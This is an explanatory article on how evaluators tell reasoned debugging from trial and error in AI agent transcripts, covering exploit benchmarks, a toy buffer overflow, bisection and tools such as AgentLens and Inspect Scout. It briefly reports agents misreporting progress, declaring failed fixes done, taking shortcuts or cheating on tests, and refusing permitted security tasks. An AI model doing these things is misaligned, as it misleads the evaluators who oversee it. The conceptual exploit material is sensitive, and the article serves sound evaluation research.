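# Systematic reasoning or brute-force search in the transcripts of AI agents on hard technical tasks

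## What do systematic reasoning and brute-force search look like in a transcript?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools. It runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, and security researchers test whether agents can also attack software. Two agents may solve the same hard task very differently. One works out why a program misbehaves and tests that explanation, while the other keeps trying things until something works. Evaluators, the people who measure what AI models can do, read the logs to find out which happened. A success based on understanding is better evidence that the agent will succeed on an unfamiliar target.

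A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on the ReAct loop. In this loop, the model writes a thought and an action, the scaffold carries out the action, and the model sees the result before it writes again.

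A transcript is the full log of one attempt at a task. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, it contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Many researchers call it a "trajectory" instead. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) write a trajectory as a sequence of triples (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where t is a thought, a an action and r its result. Most of the evidence about whether an agent is reasoning or searching by brute force is in the step from a result rᵢ to the next thought tᵢ₊₁ and action aᵢ₊₁. If the agent is reasoning, rᵢ affects what it thinks and does next. If it reads "test failed" and then declares the bug fixed, Bouzenia and Pradel label the step a misinterpretation.

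The number of tasks an agent solved doesn't show how it solved them. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on one repair task from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, reached a fix in 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps, with repeated failures and recoveries. Each attempt counts as one success. The longer path does not prove that OpenCode was guessing, since a failed action can be an informative test. Finding out requires process-level analysis, which is any study of what the agent did during the attempt. Such analysis also matters for safety, according to the UK AI Security Institute, because one of two models with similar pass rates may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress.

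### Vulnerabilities, primitives and memory

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone break the software's security. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to cause real harm, such as running unauthorised code. Getting from a vulnerability to an exploit usually takes a lot of work. In May 2026, *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and asked for a working exploit. The paper describes how an attacker starts with a small ability, such as writing a few bytes too many, and uses it to gain stronger primitives. Primitives are reusable intermediate abilities, such as reading memory that should be out of reach.

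Mitigations are built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. Some place regions of memory at random addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Others put a secret value next to sensitive data and stop the program if that value changes. With mitigations off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities. When the researchers switched the mitigations on and had the model try those 157 again, it succeeded on 45.

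Memory layout matters because a program keeps its data in long rows of numbered cells, and a write that runs past the end of one item overwrites whatever comes next. If that is unused space, nothing happens, but it may be data that the program's security depends on. An attacker therefore has to know what is stored where. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, many processes share one pool of memory and keep changing its arrangement. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why kernel exploits are especially hard.

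### One toy bug and three ways of working on it

Suppose a library runs a program at its lending desk. The program counts each reader on arrival, then stores the numbers of the books they borrow in a list with eight slots. The counter sits directly after the list in memory, and the program doesn't check how many books a reader takes. The seventeenth reader borrows nine. The program writes the ninth book's number, 4127, into the place after the last slot, so the counter now reads 4127 instead of 17. No error message appears, and the librarian reports a broken counter.

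Random retry means repeating an action, or varying it slightly, without using what the last failure showed. For example, an agent might enter the same nine books twice and get 4127 both times. It then sets the counter to zero at the start of the day, renames it, and reinstalls the compiler, but still gets 4127 every time. That number appears in the agent's own input, but no step in the log mentions this. Such a run can still pass a test that checks only the display if the agent eventually adds a line that recounts the readers just before the display, even though the ninth book still overwrites the counter.

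Hypothesis-driven debugging means stating a possible cause, predicting what a test will show, running the test and revising the explanation. In the textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller advises programmers to keep a logbook of these steps. The logbook for the library's bug would need only two entries.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
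|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line that counts readers adds the wrong amount | The counter goes wrong at that line | Print the counter after every line | It reads 17 there, and 4127 once the program stores the ninth book | Rejected |
| Storing a ninth book overwrites the counter | Eight books do no harm; with book 5200 in ninth place, the counter reads 5200 | Run both cases | As predicted | Confirmed |

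The rejected hypothesis was useful because the experiment that ruled it out also revealed the faulty line. That diagnosis leads directly to a fix, which is to check the length of the list before writing to it.

Memory-layout reasoning means working out where a program keeps its data and what a write or read at a given place will affect. Suppose every number takes four bytes and the list starts at byte 0. Counting slots from zero, slot k starts at byte 4k, so the eight slots fill bytes 0 to 31 and the counter fills bytes 32 to 35. The ninth book goes to slot 8, which starts at byte 4 × 8 = 32, where the counter is stored. An agent that does this arithmetic can predict the counter's wrong reading before it runs anything, and can also predict that a tenth book would miss the counter and land on bytes 36 to 39. In practice, memory-layout reasoning and hypothesis-driven debugging are used together.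 The arithmetic supplies a hypothesis, and one run of the program tests it.

The bug is a vulnerability because, by the same sum, whoever chooses the ninth book also chooses the counter's value. That is a small exploit primitive. Randomizing memory addresses would hide where the list begins, but the counter would still be 32 bytes past that point. A secret value between the list and the counter would expose the overwrite if the program checked it.

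### What the difference costs

The difference between reasoning and trying is easiest to see in a search problem. Suppose a program worked yesterday, and exactly one of the 1,024 changes programmers have made since then broke it. An agent that searches by halving applies the first 512 changes and runs the test. If the program fails, the bad change is among those 512; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests leave one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Trying the changes one at a time takes between 1 and 1,024 tests, or about 512 on average. An agent that picks a change at random each time and keeps no record of what it has tried needs an average of 1,024. If the number of changes doubles, halving takes one more test, while the one-by-one search takes about 512 more on average.

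*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an automated version of this search. A new release of the GNU debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs, had stopped working with Zeller's own software. The release changed 178,000 lines, and within a few hours his prototype found the one change that caused the failure. Programmers now routinely do this halving with a command, `git bisect`. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) gives an example from the Linux kernel, in which searching 10,928 versions takes roughly 14 tests.

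Zeller describes two problems with halving. Two changes may do harm only in combination, and some selections of changes produce a program that won't build. His procedure guards against the first problem by also testing the other half whenever one half passes. In his example with eight changes, this raises the number of tests from three to five, or to 14 if all eight changes are jointly to blame. Halving works because each test gives information about many candidates at once. With a combination lock, a wrong code rules out only itself, so reasoning can't improve on trying the codes in order. The board game Mastermind, which Zeller uses as a comparison, lies in between. Every guess gets a partial answer, but the answers help only a player who keeps track of them.

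### Three meanings of "brute force"

Brute-force search, broadly, means trying many candidates until one works. People who write about agents use the phrase for three activities, which are evidence of quite different things about a model.

One pattern is blind repetition, which is prolonged random retry within a single run. Bouzenia and Pradel studied 120 trajectories from three repair agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. In the failed runs, they found agents repeating identical actions or making fix after fix without testing, and not adapting to feedback. However, repetition alone is not reliable evidence of guessing. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles solved by retrieving a secret string called the flag, from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model called the flag-submission tool 60,000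 times in 710 attempts. In its longest transcripts, about 30% of the total, 95% of its messages were refusals to do the task, which it had typically typed into that tool.

Brute force can also mean that an evaluator runs the same task several times independently and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The measure pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This search takes place across runs rather than within a transcript, so each transcript may still show careful reasoning. A reader who sees only the successful transcript cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or was selected from a hundred.

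The last use of "brute force" is for deliberate enumeration within a reasoned plan. An agent working on the library's bug might borrow one book, then two, and so on up to twelve, noting the counter each time. Its log would look repetitive, but each run checks something the agent had already planned to check, and the series has an end. Wang and colleagues report that some agents did this in real exploits, getting past randomised addresses partly by "low-bit brute force", which means trying the possible values of a small unknown part of an address. Reducing a large unknown to a small one can take considerable skill. An evaluator who labels both this and blind repetition "brute force" loses the most important information, which is whether the agent was following a reasoned plan.

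### Debugging as hypothesis testing

*An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) traces research on how programmers debug back to at least 1974, and reports from that literature that developers often follow a simple strategy of hypothesis testing. Zeller turned this strategy into explicit instructions. A programmer should treat the failing program like a natural phenomenon, because the failure has shown that their understanding of it is wrong. They then follow the scientific method until the surviving hypothesis explains the earlier observations and predicts new ones, including that the failure will disappear after the fix. Zeller calls the result a diagnosis.

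A transcript full of clearly stated hypotheses may come from an agent that is methodical but wrong. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 developers to write down their hypotheses while debugging three short web programs. The developers wrote a median of two hypotheses per defect, and only 39% of the hypotheses were correct. Those who had the right hypothesis before they could run or edit the code were five times as likely to succeed. Giving developers two possible hypotheses, one of them correct, made success six times as likely, but giving them two possible locations for the fault made no significant difference. Each program had fewer than 50 lines and the participants came from one graduate course, so these multiples may not hold for large systems.

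Reverse engineers, who study programs without their source code, often to find vulnerabilities, work in a similar way. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent piece of work. All began with an overview of the program. They then scanned selected parts for patterns they recognised, used these to form hypotheses about what the code does, and tested the hypotheses in focused experiments. The results led them back to scanning. Thirteen of the 16 tested hypotheses by running the program under chosen conditions. One participant suspected that a risky piece of code could be reached only with two input files that began with a certain text, so she supplied such files and followed the execution in a debugger.

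The experts used trial and error mostly late in their work. Six of the 16 interviewed varied the program's inputs by hand to see what would change. One automated this, and told Votipka and colleagues, "I wait until I have a good feel for the inputs". Sixteen interviews can show what experts do, but hardly how common or effective each habit is. *RE-mind* (2022) took measurements, recording 16,325 minutes of work by 72 participants, 39 of them novices, on two unfamiliar programs.

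### Why most transcripts mix styles

Professional developers debug less tidily than textbooks describe. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed 12 developers on 17 debugging tasks, most of them in the developers' own codebases. None of the developers stated a formal hypothesis. They made loose guesses, many too vague to test, and used them to decide where to look next. On average they spent 57% of their time updating their mental model of the program and 13% writing the fix. In nine of the 17 tasks, a developer tried a fix and then went back to working out what was wrong. One developer spent 52 minutes on a binary search through a codebase of over a million lines to find the change that had caused a deadlock, and never opened a file to read the full code. Li and Coblenz think the developers all aimed to learn just enough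 about the system to repair it.

A labeller who counts debugging as hypothesis-driven only when the hypothesis is explicit would have to conclude that these 12 professionals did not practise it. Agents can explain even less of their reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, more than three quarters of one model's commentary messages were empty, so a reader would have to infer its hypotheses from the commands it chose.

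Another reason to mix the two approaches is that a quick guess takes little time and is often right. Even Zeller allows ten minutes of "quick-and-dirty" debugging before starting a logbook. Agents do the same. In one ExploitGym run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 interrupted a series of careful probes to try reading the secret file directly, then returned to the probes when that failed.

Some of the mixture comes from the scaffold. Rombaut distinguishes five kinds of control loop, including a cycle of generating, testing and repairing code, a loop that makes several separate attempts, and ReAct. Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one kind. When a transcript shows a fresh start after a failure, the model may have chosen it or the scaffold may have required it. Rombaut points out that earlier studies ran different agents on different models, so they could not separate the scaffold's influence from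 the model's.

All this limits what a reader can infer from surface patterns in a log. Low variety in an agent's late actions can mean that the agent is converging on a solution or that it is stuck in a loop, according to *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026). Ten runs of the same test command could be either. The difference depends on what the agent changed between runs and whether each change was related to the failure before it.

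## How do evaluators read and classify thousands of transcripts?

An expert can read only a handful of transcripts closely enough to check what the agent changed between one test and the next. A large evaluation produces thousands, many of them more than 10,000 words long, so evaluators read a sample themselves and use programs to analyze the rest. The simplest programs count messages and tool calls or search for particular words. Others use a second language model, which either applies labels the evaluators chose beforehand or writes summaries that the evaluators use to create labels afterwards.

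The UK AI Security Institute tried all of these except the summaries in its October 2025 study of capture-the-flag transcripts. It gave nine models from two developers, A and B, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, producing 6,390 transcripts. Each model worked in a ReAct loop on a Linux machine, with tools for running shell commands and Python, taking compiled programs apart and submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, overflowed its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). There was no limit on guesses at the flag.

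The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. These scores are now out of date, since no model tested was newer than May 2025. The Institute wanted to know whether the scores reflected what the models could do. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, its summary of the work, notes that an agent may fail because it refuses the task or struggles with its tools, which a pass rate doesn't show.

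### Reading by hand

The Institute's researchers began with failed transcripts from ten of the tasks and found that the models failed in recognisably different ways. A4 went back and forth between approaches, B1 kept repeating tool calls and comments, A1 asserted that it had exhausted all approaches, and B2 and B3 became long-winded and incoherent. A4 and B5, the newest models from each developer, guessed less, submitting fewer improbable flags than the others. Three of the A models built up Python scripts step by step and wrote their reasoning into the code as comments, so anyone reading only the models' messages would have missed it.

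An expert reader can follow how an agent got from a result to its next command, and can notice things that nobody thought to look for, but a hand-picked sample does not show how common those things are. The Institute concedes that it had no protocol for what its readers should record, and no sampling procedure that would put bounds on how often a feature occurs. It later used programs to measure refusals and resignations, but not vacillation or repetition, which bear more directly on whether an agent was reasoning. The only evidence for vacillation and repetition is therefore the sample, which contained only failures and so gives no information about how the successful attempts came about.

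Dubois, Zorer and colleagues later addressed part of this problem in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), which brings together advice from the evaluator METR, the Institute, its American counterpart and several research groups. They suggest reading some transcripts in full and choosing others deliberately, for example runs that ended close to a limit, runs on tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores, and successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more useful than reading the entire log. They treat reading as exploration, however, and call for systematic statistics before anyone draws conclusions.

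### Counting messages and tool calls

Counts are easy to compute and cover every transcript. Most of the Institute's transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. The counts also showed how badly refusals affected B4, the model that typed them into the flag-submission tool. About 30% of its transcripts were filled with refusals and ran to roughly 800 messages each. B4 did not engage with the task in these attempts, so the Institute could not tell whether it was able to solve those tasks, and thinks B4's pass rate might otherwise have been much higher.

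Message length showed another way that agents gave up. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, long messages became more frequent as the attempt went on and coincided with gaps in the tool calls. The agents had stopped working and were explaining why, and B2 ended one of its messages with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!"

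Evaluators can also use rules to turn counts into labels. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (September 2026) tests whether agents can find the files that contain a vulnerability. Its rules sort about 38,500 imperfect trials by 27 models according to the number of commands, the accuracy of the answer and whether the agent submitted one. The largest categories are "exhausted budget" (32.3% of the trials) and "wrong files" (27.4%). Anyone who reruns the rules will get the same labels, but the labels describe only how a trial ended. An agent that worked methodically through a large codebase and one that opened files at random both count as "exhausted budget" if they run out of commands.

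Rules that look for loops come closer to showing whether an agent was guessing, but they are unreliable. For phone-operating agents, *iOSWorld* (2026) tried flagging any run with three or more nearly identical actions in a row, but this caught too many harmless repeats, such as scrolling down a long page. The rule worked only for the open model Qwen3.5, which repeated the same swipe 38 times in one run. In one setting, the rule flagged 60 of that model's 119 failures. For the stronger models, *iOSWorld* did not try to separate loops from continued effort, judging this hard to do without human review.

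The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. *SpaceAct* (October 2026), a benchmark of 3D spatial reasoning, attributes 46% of 227 unsolved runs to loops, in which an agent keeps hitting the same obstacle or keeps rotating its camera. With other reasonable-looking thresholds, the figure ranges from 26% to 62%, so loops could explain a minority of the failures or most of them.

Even an exact count of loops needs interpreting. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) converts runs into diagrams of states and counts the moves that lead back to an earlier state. In runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, failures averaged 54.8 such loops and successes 25.3, but on WebArena, where agents use websites, failures averaged 6.4 and successes 9.9. Given a random pair of SWE-agent runs, one failed and one successful, guessing that the run with more loops failed would be right about two times in three,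 which is better than chance but much too unreliable for labelling a single transcript.

Length is a misleading sign of floundering for a similar reason. Failed runs tend to be longer, but hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which found that the relationship reverses after accounting for task difficulty. Gathering context and checking the work did distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

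### Searching for words

Evaluators can search transcripts for specific wording, which counts don't capture. The Institute searched for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and found it in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The search worked because these models used a stock phrase when they refused.

Keyword search worked less well for Dubois and colleagues, who looked for refusals in another set of capture-the-flag transcripts by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but when they read the transcripts they found clear refusals that contained none of these words, and the wording varied between generations of models. Searches are more dependable for text that ordinary software produces, such as the error message "command not found", because it never varies.

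No stock phrase identifies reasoning either. Dubois and colleagues list "wait", "actually" and "on second thought" as possible signs that a model is correcting itself, but an agent can write "wait" and then run the same command again. Evaluators can search the commands instead of the commentary, as Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) did in *RevengeBench*. In its task, which calls for experiments, an agent watches a hidden program play a game and has to write code that behaves the same way. The agent may also design opponents, called probes, to draw out behaviour that reveals the hidden program's rules. Twelve models worked on 75 hidden programs, in five rounds of up to 30 steps each. A script then checked every shell command against the keywords for five types, in order, and assigned it to the first type that matched.

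| Type, in order of priority | What the command does |
|---|---|
| Probe | Submits a test opponent |
| Write | Creates or edits a file |
| Execute | Runs any other program |
| Read | Opens, lists or searches files |
| Other | Anything else |

The resulting profiles differ sharply. Models such as DeepSeek v4 Pro mostly ran code and inspected the output, often until they had used all 30 steps. Gemma 4 31B spent more turns writing than on anything else and executed very little, which Rahmani and colleagues take as a sign that it made large edits instead of testing and fixing in small cycles. This comparison needs some caution because, under the order of priority, a single command that writes a script and immediately runs it counts as Write. A model that often does this would appear to test less than it does.

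A bigger limitation is that the types show what kind of action an agent took, but not whether it made sense. GPT-5 designed a probe that avoided walls to survive longer and expose the hidden program to more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted a probe that stood still. Both count as Probe, and Rahmani and colleagues discovered the difference by reading the transcripts. They also found agents using up their steps on analysis scripts that kept failing on the same bug. In the library example, running the program with eight books to test a prediction and rerunning it with the same nine books would both count as Execute.

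### Fixed labels and an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluators use to label or grade transcripts. It can recognise a refusal or a resignation in almost any wording. Evaluators have little choice but to use one when there are too many transcripts to read themselves. The US standards agency NIST used LLM reviewers to search its evaluations for cheating because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. For an investigation published in August, METR (2026) had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine and had to delegate much of the analysis.

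The Institute used GPT-4.1 as its judge, giving it one message at a time and asking whether the message contained the equivalent of a particular statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made that statement, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. Checking 90 failed transcripts cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would have cost around £2,100, and probably less because successful attempts were shorter.

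The Institute first gave the judge whole transcripts, but got more reliable results by giving it one message at a time. A judge given a single message cannot detect repetition across messages, such as the agent running the same command five messages earlier. This judge was also not given the tool calls or the hidden reasoning. The approach, which the Institute describes as rudimentary, covered only a subset of the transcripts and used a closed list of statements. The results were spot-checked but not statistically validated.

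The newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever triggered any of the judge's checks. B5's result may also look better than it should, because B5 left most of its messages empty and the prompt told the judge to mark an empty message as not containing the statement. The keyword search had already found B5 refusing in some of its transcripts, which illustrates why the Institute advises verifying results by several methods.

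Dubois and colleagues had their judge read entire transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. They defined four labels: no refusal, partial refusal with meaningful progress, indirect refusal by avoiding the task, and persistent refusal without any attempt. The judge sometimes started solving the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers rewrote its prompt. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples.

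That figure applies to refusals, which Dubois and colleagues call relatively objective, and the correct answers came from one of the researchers. They recommend several human raters for qualities on which people are likely to disagree. Whether an agent used what its last failure showed when it chose its next step is surely closer to those qualities than to refusals. They also advise evaluators to have the judge explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the passages it relies on, because judges sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. They list as open questions how much a judge's answers vary when it rereads the same transcript and how quickly its reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

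Human reviewers usually check what the judge has flagged. NIST confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. Missed cases can be found only by reading transcripts in which the judge flagged nothing, and Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling those too.

### Labels drawn from the data

A fixed list covers only what its writers thought of. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) started from the transcripts instead. They studied 2,981 runs, of which 701 passed and 2,280 failed. In each run, Google's Gemini 3 Flash operated ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and medical-imaging programs, through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

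Aggarwal and colleagues first had an LLM divide each run into phases and summarise the agent's behaviour in its own words. They gave it no list of categories and did not tell it whether the run had passed, so that it would not look for the failures they expected. They then had an LLM pick out recurring behaviours from random batches of summaries, without naming any particular software. After merging overlapping behaviours, they had 15 patterns. Finally, an LLM marked which of these patterns were present in each summary.

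One pattern was the retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating actions that have had no effect. On average, 78% of the steps in failed runs were part of retry loops, compared with 39% in passed runs. Agents checked their own work in 91% of passed runs and 70% of failed ones. They abandoned the program's normal interface for a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones. Someone reading a single transcript might see that switch as adaptation.

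The retry figures do not show that retrying causes failure. On the benchmark's longest tasks, many failing runs continued until they reached the step limit, which gave stuck agents more time to retry. Access problems, such as failed logins and unreachable services, took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones, so some of the retry loops may have started with an obstacle that reasoning could not have removed. Passed runs also spent 39% of their steps retrying, so a run can include a lot of retrying and still succeed.

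The procedure has weaknesses. The LLM did not receive the score, but the final screenshots may often have revealed it. The last stage worked from the summaries, so it missed anything they left out. Aggarwal and colleagues compared their pass-or-fail grader with human annotators on 60 runs and found 93.3% agreement, but they describe no comparable check of the pattern analysis.

The choice between the two approaches depends on what an evaluator wants to know. With fixed labels, another team can apply the same definitions to a new model's transcripts and compare the results, and people can check how often the judge is wrong by relabelling transcripts the judge has labelled. Labels that come from the data can reveal behaviour that nobody expected, but they depend on which runs were pooled and which model grouped them. A "retry loop" in *Gym-Anything* and a "collision loop" in *SpaceAct* have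 different definitions, so their percentages are not comparable.

In practice the approaches overlap. Aggarwal and colleagues derived 15 patterns from a set of runs, then applied them as a fixed list to the same runs. Dubois and colleagues started with fixed labels, but after reviewing the results they changed "indirect refusal" to include models abandoning a task with the excuse that it was unsolvable. They also suggest adding an "other" category, with an explanation, for cases the list does not cover. Human researchers can derive labels from data too. *Failure as a Process* gives the example of MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, which was developed using grounded theory, a method of building categories from the material itself.

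Most of these schemes classify failures, which helps developers see what to repair but doesn't show how an agent succeeded. AgentLens is an exception, since it grades the process behind passing runs.

### Inspect Scout and Docent

Evaluators no longer have to build all these tools themselves. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the company Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing transcripts, and NIST contributed to its design. The first version came out on 11 December 2025 and version 0.4.31 on 6 May 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026).

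Inspect Scout combines text searches with LLM judges. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, it can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, accepts logs from several other systems, including the coding agent Claude Code, and compares a judge's answers with human labels. Since March 2026 it has also been able to split transcripts that are too long for the judge and merge the answers by majority or with another LLM. An April update lets the judge distinguish a model's full reasoning from a summary of it and from reasoning that the developer has withheld. This matters for judging how an agent thought, because a summary may leave out false starts.

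The research organisation Transluce built Docent because a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. As of August 2026, a user asks a question in plain language, and a coding agent turns it into a short program, which Transluce's *Analysis Plans* documentation describes in detail. Some steps of the program query a database, for example to select 100 transcripts, and in others a language model reads the results. In the documentation's main example, one model describes the mistakes in each transcript in a sentence or two, and a second model sorts all the descriptions into five to ten groups. The user can then have each group divided further until the categories are specific enough to suggest a fix.

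This makes labels from the data much easier to produce than they were for Aggarwal and colleagues, but it also makes it easy to ask a leading question. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts will probably come up with a difference, whether or not there is one. To find out whether one model explores files less before it starts coding, Transluce recommends having the judge estimate the time spent exploring in each transcript and then looking at a chart of the estimates, rather than asking the judge to compare the models. Transluce considers direct comparisons by a language model useful for proposing hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

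## How often does a successful run succeed by trial and error?

The most direct published measurement comes from software repair. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, May 2026) graded 1,136 successful runs by a coding agent and classed 10.7% as Lucky Passes, meaning the agent passed the tests through a weak process. It classed only 3.7% of the successes as brute force, but nearly half contained at least one blind retry. The share of successes attributed to trial and error therefore depends heavily on how much of it a run must contain to count.

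Sahoo and colleagues at Microsoft started with 2,614 runs of the agent OpenHands on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-Bench's bug reports. The runs used eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, all of which newer models have since overtaken. AgentLens evaluates a run by comparing it with other successful runs on the same task. Only 47 tasks had the five successful runs this required, which left 1,136 successful runs and 679 failed ones.

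### From a log to a score

AgentLens first uses rules to label each action as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label also depends on earlier actions, so reading a file at the start of a run is exploration, but rereading it after changing it is verification. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules gave the same label for 93.8% of those.

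AgentLens next merges successful runs of the same task into a reference graph, leaving out the run it is about to score. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, and the graph branches where they diverge. Actions can be equivalent without being identical, such as when two agents read overlapping parts of a file or use different commands for the same search. Each path through the graph is one known way of solving the task.

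AgentLens then takes four measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Alignment, S, is high if the run contains the actions on the closest path, in the same order and with few extra ones.
- Coverage, C, is the share of all actions in the graph that the run contains, in any order.
- Coherence, H, is high if the run moves forward from exploration to implementation to verification, without going back or retrying blindly.
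- Timing, T, compares the mix of labels in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the reference.

The combined score is 20% alignment, 15% coverage, 30% coherence and 35% timing:

f = 0.20S + 0.15C + 0.30H + 0.35T

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278 runs on ten other tasks. Their example values for orderly work (S = 86, C = 80, H = 100, T = 92) give a score of about 91, and their example values for chaotic work (S = 27, C = 20, H = 51, T = 38) give 37.

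Coherence is the measurement closest to the question of trial and error. If F is the number of forward moves between stages, B the number of backward moves, r the number of blind retries and n the number of transitions between actions, then

H = 100 × F / (F + B) × (1 − r/n)

A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries among twelve transitions gets 100 × 6/8 × 8/12 = 50.

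A second score, q, decides which tier a run belongs to:

q = 0.25P + 0.25H + 0.18G + 0.12W + 0.10S + 0.10O

Here P is coverage of the closest path alone, G is the share of the reference's stages that the run reached, and W is the similarity in the order of stages. O is 100 for a run that passed and 0 for one that failed, so passing adds ten points to q. A successful run is Ideal if q is at least 70, Solid if q is at least 47 but below 70, and Lucky if q is below 47. Of the successful runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky.

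Scores varied widely among five successful runs on one bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. GPT-4o scored 88 after it found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. Opus 4.6 stopped after four actions without testing its edit and scored 33. GPT-4.1 took 34 actions, mostly repeated reading and searching, and scored 22.

### What "Lucky" covers

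Fixed rules divide the 122 Lucky Passes into five categories, only one of which is brute force.

| Category | What happened, according to the rules | Runs | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | Blind retries, cycles or other thrashing before something worked | 42 | 3.7% |
| Incomplete implementation | A partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 3.6% |
| Minimal and unverified | A fix within eight actions, with no testing | 19 | 1.7% |
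| Divergent but valid | A sound solution unlike the reference runs | 15 | 1.3% |
| Excessive exploration | A very long, unfocused run | 5 | 0.4% |

The minimal fixes contain no trial and error. An agent that repairs a bug in four actions and doesn't test the result is careless, but it may well have understood the bug. Excessive exploration isn't necessarily a search for a fix. In one of these runs, GPT-4.1 made the right edit at its sixth action, saw the tests pass at the 43rd, and kept listing and reading files until the 100th. The rules infer incomplete fixes from low overlap with the reference runs, so these fixes are at most a sign of weak tests.

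Splitting the label this way changes how the models compare. The last column below shows each model's brute-force runs divided by its total successes.

| Model | Attempts that passed | Passes labelled Lucky | Passes labelled brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 0 of 196 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 2 of 197 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 5 of 187 (2.7%) |
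| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 12 of 155 (7.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 18 of 112 (16.1%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 1 of 111 (0.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 2 of 105 (1.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 2 of 73 (2.7%) |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex have almost the same Lucky rate, but Opus 4.6 mostly got that label for skipping tests. It produced 17 of the 19 minimal fixes. GPT-4.1 is the only model for which brute force accounts for a large share of successes.

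Even the 3.7% figure could be too high or too low. One of the 42 brute-force runs, by GPT-5.2-Codex on the plotting library Matplotlib, began by searching the wrong folder. The agent then found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made a single edit and tested it, including on edge cases. Under the rules, the run had two blind retries and 12 wasted actions out of 18. It was inefficient, but the agent did not find its fix by trying many candidates, since its only edit was correct.

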